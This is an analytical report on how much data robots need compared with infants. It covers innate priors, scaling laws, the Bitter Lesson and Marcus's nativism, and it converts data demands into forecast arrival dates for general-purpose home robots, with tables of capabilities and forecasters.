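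A robot that works well enough to sell collects data on the job that improves it and helps it learn related tasks. Goldberg's examples of this "data flywheel" are Waymo's robot taxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he cofounded. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and call a person for help. In four years they sorted over 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package.

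This has clear advantages over filming people, because the recordings contain the robot's own commands and failures, and customers pay for the work that produces them. But the fleet produced 22 years of data in four years, or 5.5 years of data a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 18,000 years. If the fleet's output doubled every year, it would still take about 14 years.

The lack of variety in the data is a greater difficulty. Goldberg notes that most industrial robots repeat one task so often that their data are of little use for general training. Sorting is more varied than welding because every package differs, but in the experiments with handheld grippers, extra demonstrations in the same setting soon stopped helping. Ambi extended its machines from sorting to stacking, but getting to kitchens would take many more such steps, each requiring a product that somebody wants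 to buy.

### Requirements that change with the learner

Cotra's anchors, LeCun's bytes and Goldberg's years carry the same risk. Each is an amount that one learner used, and it's easy to read it as the amount another learner needs. The scaling law from Generalist's GEN-0 work makes the mistake easier to see. Rearranged to give the data required for a target error L, it becomes

D = D_c × L^(−1/α)

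D_c and α depend on the kind of network, task and data, so changing any of these changes D. For example, the Zero-shot World Model and V-JEPA 2 learned very different amounts from the same children's video.

Large language models that predict text equally well can still differ in ability. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical text prediction errors after pretraining, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. The gains came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

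Cotra's report spread its forecast over 13 orders of magnitude and allowed for better algorithms, though it underestimated how much they would improve. LeCun's and Goldberg's calculations include no term for the learner.

A child's experience is enough to learn what a child learns, given a human body and whatever humans inherit. The best possible learner with the same start would therefore need no more experience than a child. A machine with a better start might need less, but a robot with as many hours of experience as a child wouldn't necessarily learn what the child learns.

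## How much was built in, compared across the cases

Every learner in the earlier sections had some structure before its experience or training began. In this table, a dash means the column applies only to machines, and an empty cell marks something nobody has measured.

| Learner | Present at the start | Experience before the test | What the learner could then do | What stood in for innate structure |
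|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants of 3.5 months, rotating screen | | About 1,065 waking hours | Look longer when the screen passes through a hidden box | – |
| Chicks raised with one virtual object | Urge to follow the object, and probably some way of keeping track of it | About 48 waking hours | Go to the screen hiding the object | – |
| Networks in a copy of the chicks' chamber | Random connections | 80,000 images, each shown 100 times | Recognize an object from new angles | A rule that views close together in time should match |
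| Zero-shot World Model | Random connections | 132 hours of one child's video | Judge motion, depth and simple pushes | Lopsided masking and hand-written readouts |
| Infants taking their first steps | Stepping rhythm with two muscle patterns | | Walk alone at about 12 months | – |
| Four-legged robot in *DayDreamer* | Four legs, which make balancing easier | About one hour of real practice | Roll over, stand and walk on a flat floor | A learned world model to practice in |
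| Figure's System 0 | A body of known dimensions | Over 1,000 hours of human motion, plus simulated practice | Keep a humanoid balanced during chores | Human recordings and a physics simulator |
| Infants using their hands | Grasp reflex | About 730 hours of holding things | Pick up a pea between finger and thumb | – |
| GEN-1 | Mostly random connections | Over 500,000 hours of people's work, then about one hour of robot data per task | Fold boxes and pack phones | Pretraining on people's movements |
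| Helix 2.5 | Random connections and known joints | Video of people (hours unpublished), then robot recordings of each chore | Complete 56 percent of chores in unfamiliar homes | Pretraining on people, probably with a separate balance controller |

The empty cells concern what newborns expect of hidden objects, and how much kicking and crawling infants need before they can walk.

### Where the evidence for innate structure is strongest

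Newborns step and grip within days of birth, so these reflexes are almost certainly innate, as is the body itself. The evidence for innate attention is nearly as strong. Newborns turn toward faces, which *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) attributes to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. Some learning machinery must also be innate, because a brain without any could never acquire it.

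Researchers disagree most about knowledge of objects. Wood and colleagues list two signs of a built-in bias in a learner: it draws conclusions that go beyond its experience, and it can't learn some patterns. Their chicks showed both signs, since they kept track of hidden objects without practice and failed to learn that objects can teleport. But a brain circuit that only marks the mother's last position, as Byrnes suggests, would also produce both signs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that chicks have something built in, but weaker evidence that this is knowledge about objects.

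A chick might also get such knowledge from an innate way of learning. Wood and colleagues point to the spontaneous activity in the retina before hatching and to a learning rule that strengthens connections between cells that fire at nearly the same time. They cite simulations in which networks with both developed useful priors for vision. If the same happens in the egg, the chick has learned about objects before it hatches, and innate knowledge becomes hard to separate from an innate way of learning.

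### How machines obtained similar structure

Machines have obtained comparable structure by design, through pretraining, and by borrowing it from people or simulators.

Engineers build structure into a network when they choose what it has to predict or how its parts fit together. The masking and readouts of the Zero-shot World Model are examples. Figure's *Helix* describes a model with a slow network for high-level goals and a fast one that turns the slow network's output into movements 200 times a second. Figure's engineers chose to run planning and movement at different speeds, though they didn't program skills such as picking up a cup.

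Through pretraining, a network acquires structure that nobody designed. Generalist found that in some tests GEN-1 could match GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data and fine-tuning. To achieve this reduction for each new task, the company had nearly doubled its collection of recordings and also improved its methods.

Much of what GEN-1 learned in pretraining came from recordings of people wearing pincers called "data hands", according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Each recording contains an adult's choices about where to grip and what to do next, made using skills the adult had years to learn. Teleoperation relies even more on adult skill, because the operator supplies commands for the robot's own body. Dupoux and colleagues point out that this avoids translating movements from one body to another, but limits how many skills engineers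 can add and how fast and agile those skills are.

Engineers also build physical rules into simulators. Simulated bodies are solid and move along continuous paths, two of the principles Spelke thinks infants are born with. A network trained in a simulator isn't given these rules directly, but the motion it learns from follows them.

### The three explanations of the data difference

Innate knowledge that hidden objects persist can explain very little of the gap between infants and GEN-1. Even if infants have to learn this, they do so by about 1,065 hours, so being born with it could save them at most that much time, or 0.2 percent of GEN-1's half a million hours. This limit applies only to the expectation that the rotating-screen experiment tests, and other innate structure might save far more. Nobody knows how much longer infants would take to pick up a pea if they had hard fingertips or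 no grasp reflex.

There is better evidence that the learning method matters. The Zero-shot World Model did far better than V-JEPA 2 on the physics test after training on the same children's video, so changing only the learning method can make a large difference. This doesn't show that brains have a better method than robot networks, because nobody understands the brain's learning rule well enough to run it on GEN-1's recordings.

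The third explanation, that the comparison is between unlike things, explains a good deal. The ratio of machine experience to animal experience varies widely between cases. The networks in the virtual chamber learned from about 2.2 hours' worth of images, while the chicks had 84 waking hours, a ratio of 0.03. For hand skills, GEN-1's recordings are about 685 times as long as an infant's 730 hours of holding things. These ratios differ by a factor of about 26,000. If every repeated showing of an image counts as new experience, the first ratio rises to 2.6, and the two still differ by a factor of about 260.

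GEN-1's total of half a million hours isn't a minimum, either. The Tsinghua group's robots learned to fold towels from one afternoon of recordings. They learned only that task, and had the help of a pretrained vision network, so those recordings don't substitute for GEN-1's data. But the result suggests that much of the factor of 137 reflects the range of tasks a company wants to cover and the amount of data it can afford.

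### Why infant hours don't convert into robot hours

Suppose the scaling law from the GEN-0 work described both infants and robots, and that researchers could measure their errors on the same scale. The number of robot hours equivalent to one infant hour on a given task would then be

c = (D_robot / D_infant) × L^(1/α_infant − 1/α_robot)

where each D is that learner's constant D_c, measured in hours, and L is the target error. Even for a single task, c stays the same at every level of skill only if the two exponents are equal. If the infant's exponent were 0.2 and the robot's 0.1, halving the target error would make c 32 times as large. A different task would have different constants and therefore a different rate.

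The hours also differ in content. Infants choose much of their data. Dupoux and colleagues cite evidence that infants look most at sequences of intermediate complexity, so they spend less time on what they already know or can't yet follow. Infants also act on what they see. An infant who pushes a cup off a table can find out whether the push made it fall, which is harder to learn by watching. The infant also feels the cup, while most robot recordings contain no touch data.

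All of this makes an hour of an infant's experience more informative. But teleoperated robots get demonstrations of joint motion, which infants lack. According to Dupoux and colleagues, infants don't even start out by imitating how other people walk. Whether the infant's advantages outweigh the robot's depends on the task, and especially on how much touch it requires.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods that make use of computation work best in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Programs with researchers' own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or images built in do better at first, but their progress levels off and programs based on search and learning overtake them. Sutton would therefore build in only the methods a machine needs to make its own discoveries.

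Recent robots provide a lot of evidence for his view. System 0 replaced much of Figure's hand-written code, and Epoch AI reports that most of the manipulation results it reviewed relied on large-scale pretraining. Figure introduced Index with the slogan "Generalization is a Data Problem".

But Sutton's reasoning is about the price of computation, and recordings don't get cheaper for the same reason, since a person still has to work for an hour to film an hour of work. Figure first tried to buy its data, and says that no vendor could supply enough of the quality and variety it wanted. Sutton's lesson applies almost unchanged to walking, because a simulator turns computation into experience, but less well to hand skills, for which simulators are worse. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, raises the relevant question of which problems search and learning can solve and which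 they can't.

Aw and colleagues argue that scale is enough when data are abundant, but that built-in structure is the right choice when data are limited, as they are for a child. They add that evolution could have found such structure by search, which would make their results consistent with Sutton's Bitter Lesson. But this reading makes the lesson very hard to refute, since almost any useful structure could count as the product of some earlier search.

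In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning* (2023), the philosopher Cameron Buckner offers a more testable reading, in which the structure worth adding is the kind that helps a model benefit more from extra computation and capacity. Training on more video gives a rough test of this. It made the Zero-shot World Model better at finding motion but hardly any better at outlining objects. By this standard, the structure that helps the model find motion seems more worth adding than the readout that outlines objects.

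### Marcus's case for innate machinery

The psychologist Gary Marcus describes any mind or machine with a simple formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a.

Marcus's main example is a family of game-playing programs from DeepMind that learned by playing against themselves. DeepMind's programmers gave the Go program the rules, a method for searching through moves and countermoves, and a way to exploit the symmetries of a Go board, although DeepMind wrote that the program started from a blank slate. When DeepMind moved on to chess, which lacks those symmetries, it left out the part that exploited them. An earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games had much less built in, and Marcus suspects it would have failed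 at Go.

Marcus is right that none of these machines was a blank slate, and the same is true of every machine in the table. It is harder to defend his list of ten things that an intelligent machine might need from the start, which include representations of objects, a capacity to represent obstacles and paths, and causality. PLATO, which had separate codes for objects, did better than comparable networks without them, but GEN-1 learned to fold boxes apparently without any hand-written representation of a box. Marcus admits that this part of his case is weaker, because nobody had searched systematically for the innate knowledge that helps most.

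Marcus also suggests that a robot might do better to leave the factory already able to walk than to learn by falling over. Engineers can now build such robots without programming the walking by hand. They train a network in a simulator and copy it onto each machine.

### Rationalists and moderate empiricists

In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) describe the dispute as one about the acquisition base, their term for all the unlearned psychological structure from which a person acquires concepts. Empiricists limit this base largely to the senses, movement and general-purpose learning, while rationalists add abstract representations or ways of learning that suit only one subject.

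By this standard, the Zero-shot World Model is partly rationalist. Its masking works on any video, but the readout that groups whatever moves together is specific to objects. Aw and colleagues present the model as a challenge to strong nativism, but one of its unlearned parts is the kind rationalists predict.

Margolis and Laurence also think that Spelke's six systems are too narrow a version of rationalism. The acquisition base might include biases in attention and memory, particular motivations, and structures that appear only after birth. The chicks' urge to follow an object and newborns' interest in faces fit this broader version well. But innate structure that can appear at any age is hard to test for, because an ability that appears late could also have been learned.

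The cases here can't settle the wider theory in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (Laurence and Margolis, 2024). That theory rests on seven arguments taken together, and it concerns where human concepts come from, not what a robot needs.

Buckner accepts plenty of innate structure but expects it to be general-purpose. He judges generality by the range of inputs a structure responds to, so a memory that can store any experience counts as general, unlike a mechanism that flicks out the tongue only at flies. In UC Irvine's *Moderate Empiricism and Deep Learning Research* (2023), he lists perception, memory, imagination, attention and empathy as general faculties. He argues against Marcus that searching through possible moves suits many problems besides Go, so building it in is consistent with empiricism. He is more suspicious of network settings that DeepMind tuned to Go.

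Most of the machines fit Buckner's view, because convolution, lopsided masking and the rule that matches nearby moments all work on a wide range of material. The chicks' rigid expectations about hidden objects fit it less well. Buckner allows that less flexible animals, such as insects and amphibians, might depend on rigid innate representations, and that we could infer little about people from this. It isn't obvious that chicks belong in that group.

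He proposes to settle the matter by comparing machines built on nativist principles with machines built on empiricist ones. The closest existing comparisons had mixed results. PLATO's win favors the nativists because it relied on structure specific to objects, while the Zero-shot World Model beat V-JEPA 2 partly because of its masking, which is general. The answer may well differ from one subject to another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows. For example, infants start with a stepping rhythm but have to learn which slopes are safe.

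### A controller that decides what to learn

Dupoux and colleagues think current machines lack control over their own learning. They divide learning between System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting. In their proposal, a third part, System M, follows rules fixed from birth. It monitors signals such as surprise and uncertainty and controls when the learner watches, explores or practices.

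Yann LeCun, one of the new proposal's three authors, had argued in 2017 that none of the ten items on Marcus's list needed to be innate. System M mostly controls learning and contains little knowledge of the world, so the proposal is less of a reversal than it seems. System M does, however, respond to a few built-in signals, such as direct gaze, heights and looming objects.

This is the only one of the five positions that deals directly with how infants choose their data, as Stahl and Feigenson's infants did when they tested the surprising toys. But System M is a sketch that has not been built or tested. Its proponents also expect that a better combination of watching and acting would let robots learn from human video without any teleoperation. Figure and Nvidia have reduced their need for robot data but haven't eliminated it.

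Under the proposal, a program would search for good starting settings, φ, by running whole simulated lives, instead of engineers writing System M by hand. Each φ specifies the starting state of all three systems. The learner then develops in its environment, and the program scores the result and adjusts φ. Each life provides only one score, so the search might need millions of lives. A million lives, each as long as an infant's waking hours in one year, would total 3.65 billion hours. Running 200,000 simulations at a time in real time would take about two years, and faster simulators would shorten that. Building a simulator good enough to raise a learner in would probably be harder than running that many lives.

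### Whether engineers must supply the prior by hand

Even if infants are born with a prior that saves them a lot of data, engineers don't necessarily have to write the same prior into a robot. The robot could learn it in pretraining or from recordings of people, and with a different body or job it might not need it at all. GEN-1.5, for example, can often copy a task from one demonstration because of what it learned beforehand, though Generalist never deliberately gave it that ability.

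Learning a prior is also less wasteful for robots than it would be for babies, because a company can train one network and copy it, while each baby would have to learn the prior for itself. If 10,000 robots have bodies similar enough to share a network, half a million hours of recordings comes to 50 hours per robot. Copying therefore addresses Marcus's worry that machines without innate structure would each have to repeat much of what evolution has already done.

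The reverse inference fails as well, since babies may be born with knowledge that a network can learn from video.

Building in structure by hand can still be worthwhile, especially where recordings are scarce, as they are for touch. Hand-built structure helped Edward Johns and colleagues teach a robot each task from a single demonstration. Whether it is worthwhile for other skills depends on how much it would cost to record enough data instead.

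## From data demands to arrival dates

Forecasts for general-purpose robots range from the end of 2026 to some time after 2036, and the forecasters often have different machines in mind. They have to define what counts as arrival before they can turn data demands into dates.

The wording of a survey question can move a forecast by decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The group gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Since an occupation is little more than a set of tasks, the wording probably explains most of the 69-year gap.

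### What would count as arrival

*Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), defines six household tasks concretely enough to test. The table gives shortened definitions and the report's ratings from February 2026.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Shirts, towels, trousers and sheets, at up to ten times a person's time | Validated in lab |
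| Tidy a bedroom | Put loose items away and make a slept-in bed | Validated in lab |
| Clean a kitchen | Load and start the dishwasher, store clean items, wipe surfaces | Significant limits in lab |
| Take out the trash | Remove and close the bag, carry it to an outdoor bin | Significant limits in lab |
| Water plants | Use an ordinary watering can on unfamiliar plants and pots | Significant limits in lab |
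| Cook simple meals | Make a sandwich, pasta and a salad, and learn similar recipes from under ten demonstrations | Early research stage |

They estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability would have a large market even at about $20,000.

This report uses a stricter working definition. A general-purpose home robot has arrived when one machine can do all six tasks in homes absent from its training data, complete 99 percent of its attempts without human help, on site or remote, take no more than ten times as long as a person, and cost no more than $20,000. The higher success rate matters because chores are frequent. A robot that does ten a day fails about once a day at 90 percent, once every ten days at 99 percent, and once every 100 days at 99.9 percent.

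Showing that a robot meets this standard takes more trials than companies usually run. A robot must succeed 299 times in a row before an observer can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. Figure tested its humanoid 140 times on each chore. Even if every trial had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 2 percent.

Robots have already arrived if we drop some of the conditions. DYNA Robotics' robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed the quality check. But these were uniform items in a commercial laundry. Physical Intelligence, whose robots can fold clothes in an unfamiliar home, reports 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. On the harder tests inspired by Benjie Holson's challenge, such as using a key, its robots averaged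 around 52 percent.

Consumers can also order 1X's home humanoid, Neo, for $20,000. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in *MIT Technology Review*, Neo still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Figure's humanoid, which Rivière and Denain price at $130,000, is too expensive to meet the definition. If each machine lasted five years, Neo would cost about $11 a day and Figure's robot about $71.

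### If data were the only limit

Generalist's collection of recordings grew from 270,000 hours to 500,000 in about five months. If it was growing exponentially, the doubling time was

T = 5 months × ln 2 / ln(500,000 / 270,000) ≈ 5.6 months

and the time needed to collect k times as much data is T × log₂ k. The second column below uses that pace, and the third assumes that data double once a year.

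| Data needed, as a multiple of today's | Months at Generalist's pace | Months with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 40 |
| 100 | 37 | 80 |
| 137 | 40 | 85 |
| 685 | 53 | 113 |

The last two rows use the ratios from earlier comparisons of GEN-1's recordings with an infant's waking hours and with the time an infant spends holding things. If the whole difference came from innate priors, and a robot without them had to make up for it with recordings, the outcome of the dispute between nativists and empiricists would change the arrival date by three and a half to nine and a half years. This delay is modest for such large factors because each doubling of the data requirement adds only one doubling time.

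The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of exponential growth, which two totals aren't enough to establish. Generalist's totals also fit a steady rate of 46,000 hours a month. At that rate, reaching ten times as much data would take about eight years, and reaching 100 times as much would take about 90. When Generalist announced GEN-0, it said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. Without any increase, that rate would have brought the total to about 480,000 hours by the time of GEN-1.

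The faster pace has a precedent. Potter cites Epoch AI's finding that the datasets used to train language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But most of that text already existed, so it was much easier to collect.

Video of people is cheaper, and by October 2026 people were uploading about 50,400 hours of it a day to Figure's Index. At that rate, collecting 50 million hours, or 100 times GEN-1's collection, would take 2.7 years. But an hour of this video may be less useful for training robots than an hour of Generalist's recordings.

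Recordings of robots at work in people's homes may be the hardest to get. *给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (2026), a commentary from the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, points out that household data are private, so companies can't collect them on the scale possible in factories. At a trade fair in Wuzhen in November, several Chinese companies said they plan to get around this by putting robots in hotels, laundries and care facilities first, and moving into homes once the robots have learned more.

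### From 56 percent to 99 percent

Figure's humanoid completed 56 percent of its chores in unfamiliar homes. Getting from there to 99 percent means cutting failures from 44 in 100 to one, a 44-fold reduction. If failures fall as a power of the amount of data, then

F(D) = A × D^(−β)

where F is the failure rate, D the amount of data, A a constant and β the exponent that determines how fast extra data pay off. Cutting failures by a factor of r requires r^(1/β) times as much data.

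Each cell below gives the multiple of today's data needed, then the wait in years, first at Generalist's pace and then with yearly doubling. The three exponents are illustrative.

| Target | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4 times; 1.0 or 2.1 | 19 times; 2.0 or 4.3 | 140 times; 3.3 or 7.1 |
| 99% | 44 times; 2.6 or 5.5 | 1,900 times; 5.1 or 10.9 | 300,000 times; 8.5 or 18.2 |
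| 99.9% | 440 times; 4.1 or 8.8 | 190,000 times; 8.2 or 17.6 | 650 million times; 13.7 or 29.3 |

Counting from Figure's test in September 2026, the arrival dates in the middle row range from 2029 to 2044. All of that spread comes from the exponent and the pace of data collection. The choice between 90 and 99 percent also matters more than most disagreements about priors, because at β = 0.5, reaching 99 percent takes 100 times as much data as reaching 90 percent.

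Some of these cells call for more data than anyone would collect. For example, 300,000 times GEN-1's half million hours is 150 billion hours, which would take 75 million people a year of full-time work and cost $1.5 trillion at $10 an hour. If the exponent is that low, companies will have to find a better method or settle for a less reliable robot.

There is little published evidence about which column is right. Figure's and Generalist's scaling laws don't cover success rates. Figure has published two success rates, but one is for a network trained without Index data, so they can't be used to fit a power law. The fall in failures between GEN-0 and GEN-1 would imply a β of about 5.8, but Generalist changed many things besides the amount of data.

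In the Tsinghua group's experiments, the shortfall from a perfect score on new objects roughly halved when robots trained with 32 objects instead of eight, which gives a rough estimate of β = 0.5. But the robots did one task at a time in a familiar room, and near misses earned partial credit. The rarest failures in a real home may also be much harder to remove than the common ones.

The improvement needed also depends on whether the power law describes failures to clear the whole room or failures on individual toys. Figure's robot cleared all the toys in 40 percent of attempts, so to reach 99 percent, its failure rate per attempt would have to fall 60-fold. With 14 toys in a room and independent failures, the failure rate per toy would have to fall from about 6 percent to 0.07 percent, nearly 90-fold.

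On the other hand, the table assumes that robots never get better at learning from a given amount of data. If improved methods halved the data requirement every year while the data doubled every year, reaching 99 percent at β = 0.5 would take 5.5 years instead of 10.9. Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly because it underestimated this kind of improvement.

Practice on one task can also raise reliability faster than general data can. In a 24-hour run, a DYNA robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4 percent success rate and no human help. A household robot could in principle learn through practice to fold its own family's towels reliably, if its owner tolerated the failures while it learned.

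### What more data can't fix

A robot needs several things besides training data, and companies can work on many of them at once. Roughly,

arrival = latest of (data, hands, power, safety, cost) + time to manufacture and sell

If there were enough data by 2031 but no sufficiently good robot hands until 2035, a prior that saved three years of data collection wouldn't bring the arrival date forward. The months calculated above bring it forward only while data are the slowest part.

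Ken Goldberg thinks hands are a serious limit. In The Week's *The robot revolution*, he says no robot can pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. That seems too strong, since Rivière and Denain describe a demonstration in which Figure's humanoid moved glasses between a sink, a dishwasher and a cabinet. But the robot didn't handle any forks or knives, and moving sturdy glasses is easier than picking up a wine glass by the stem. More recordings won't give a gripper the touch sensors or separate fingers it lacks.

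Power is a smaller problem in a home than elsewhere. The best four-legged robots run for up to two hours on a charge, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours. FT中文网's *AI does not mean the robots are coming* points out that a longer-lasting battery makes a robot bulkier, weaker or more expensive, however good its software. But a home robot can recharge between chores, while a warehouse robot loses paid work time when it recharges.

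Safety is harder. In his 2025 essay on dexterity, Rodney Brooks advised people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot, because it can fall. A 70-kilogram humanoid releases about 550 joules if its center of mass drops 80 centimeters. A robot of the same shape and half the height would weigh an eighth as much and fall half as far, releasing a sixteenth of the energy. A small or wheeled robot is therefore easier to make safe, but it can't reach as many shelves.

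Companies must also show that their home robots are safe. A million robots doing ten chores a day would do 3.65 billion a year, so one injury in every million chores would mean 3,650 injuries. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower than one in a million, a company would need about three million chores without an injury. About 820 robots working at the same pace would take a year to do that many, and the company would have to start again after any major change to the software. Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) adds the risk of hacking, since a home robot carries cameras and microphones and its maker needs remote access for repairs.

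In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids serving coffee and changing sheets in care homes in 2036, but think this will stay fiction unless robots become safe enough. A care home may be an easier place to start than a house where an elderly person lives alone, because it has staff who can step in.

Factories will also need time to build the machines. *Media Monitor* puts 2025 humanoid shipments at roughly 15,000. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a count by Counterpoint Research of more than 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth, so it is better evidence of robots' use in entertainment than in housework.

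凤凰网's *通用人形机器人，未来3年没戏？* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, in an interview with Chinese state television, predicted at least a billion humanoids within ten years. If 55,000 ship in 2026, annual production would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year for ten years to reach that total. Shipments have recently grown at least that fast. But in the tenth year factories would make over 600 million robots, more than six times the number of motor vehicles the world now builds annually.

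Buyers may be slow as well. In a post on his site, Brooks writes that it takes decades, essentially a human lifetime, to deploy a technology widely enough to reshape the world economy. Smartphones are a partial counterexample, since about three quarters of American adults had one within ten years of the first iPhone. But they cost far less than $20,000, and buyers didn't have to trust them to work safely around small children.

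### Who is forecasting what

Musk's sales date and the forecasts by Jensen Huang, Yann LeCun, Jonathan Hurst and Morgan Stanley come from *Media Monitor*. The Wuzhen forecast comes from *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (2026), a report in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*. Bank of America's forecast comes from *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest | Assumption about data |
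|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia (January 2026) | Humanoids match human-level ability in 2026 | Nvidia sells chips for robots | The approach behind chatbots works for movement |
| Elon Musk, Tesla (2026) | Public sales of Tesla's Optimus possible by the end of 2027 | Tesla makes Optimus | The same |
| Robotics industry at Wuzhen (November 2026) | Home patrol, fetching and simple tidying in three to five years | Many sell such robots | Hotels and care facilities can supply data that homes can't |
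| Jonathan Hurst, Agility Robotics (October 2026) | Useful work in homes in about ten years | Agility sells robots for warehouses | More data is the wrong answer |
| Yann LeCun (January 2026) | No date; no humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful | Runs a start-up with a rival approach | What works for language doesn't work for robots |
| Marc Theermann, Boston Dynamics (2025) | Doubts that humanoids will be in homes in the foreseeable future | Sells industrial robots | None given |
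| Rodney Brooks (March 2025) | Robot hands remain far behind human ones beyond 2036 | His company makes wheeled warehouse robots | Companies are collecting the wrong kind |
| Morgan Stanley | Nearly 1 billion humanoids by 2050 | Sells research and services to investors | The approach behind chatbots works for movement |
| Bank of America (March 2026) | More people own a humanoid than a car by 2060 | The same | None given |

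The optimists mostly sell humanoids or the chips inside them, and the skeptics mostly sell other kinds of robot, so accounting for self-interest lowers confidence in both groups without favoring either. Translating their views into the reliability formula is more helpful. For Huang and Musk to be right, the exponent must be high or methods must improve rapidly. Hurst and LeCun are in effect saying that the exponent is close to zero for chores outside the training data, in which case no amount of the same data would be enough.

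There is little evidence on whether robots can do unfamiliar chores. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, apparently without training on that task. The company later found a small amount of relevant material in the training data. That leaves the optimists without a clear case of a robot doing a wholly new chore. It doesn't prove LeCun right, though, since a robot that needs only a few related examples is still useful.

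The deadline for Huang's forecast is less than a month away, and nothing published suggests that it will come true. Predictions in expert surveys have also been too early. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median estimate of 5.6 years until a machine could fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee, or about the start of 2022. Four years after that date, DYNA's robot was folding napkins at about 60 percent of a person's speed, and most other robots took several times as long as people.

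Brooks has the longest public record. In 2018 he predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, would not appear as an expensive product before 2030 or as an affordable one before 2035. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little optimistic. He has since dropped the long tables of dates, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, but still reviews his newer predictions every year.

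Brooks's record isn't directly comparable with Musk's, because it's easier to be right that something won't happen before a given date than to be right about when it will. Brooks's claim about hands could also come true while robots do most chores with grippers. He also predicts that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to be near people unless they get new mechanical designs, which more directly challenges the companies planning to sell them for homes.

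Forecasting markets have been little help so far. A widely cited question about general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a system to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. The system must also pass written and programming tests, so the forecast date doesn't isolate progress in robotics.

### What should change a forecast

The most useful new evidence would be another test like Figure's, using a network trained on four times as much video, with everything else unchanged. Success should rise from 56 percent to 89 percent if β is 1, to 78 percent if β is 0.5, and to 71 percent if β is 0.3. With 420 attempts, the margin of error on each result would be only about four points, or somewhat more if failures cluster in particular homes. A result near 89 percent should bring most forecasts forward by years. A result below 65 percent would be a strong reason to push them back,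 or to expect progress only from a change of method.

A robot doing a chore missing from its training data, in a home it had never seen, would be stronger evidence than another ten-point gain on towel tasks. To show this, Generalist or Figure would need to search the training data for related examples first, and test the robot without a demonstration. LeCun and Hurst would look right if several companies' robots failed this test while the companies' data grew tenfold.

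Demonstration videos should change a forecast very little. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid anything the robot can't handle. He adds that the public can't try the robots for itself, as it can with ChatGPT. Customers' reports on Neo or Optimus would be better evidence, especially if the makers disclosed how often a remote operator took over. If takeovers fell steadily from most tasks to one in a hundred, that would support an early date even if the robots remained slow.

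Investors may get some of these figures before homeowners do. Agility Robotics listed its shares in November 2026. In *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, Black (2026) expects the company's quarterly reports to cover demand, safety problems and how its robots compare with human workers. Black sees the cost of Agility's machines as a hurdle. Falling prices and repeat orders would support an earlier forecast arrival date, although mainly for warehouses. A serious injury in a home could delay sales everywhere, regardless of how much data companies had collected.
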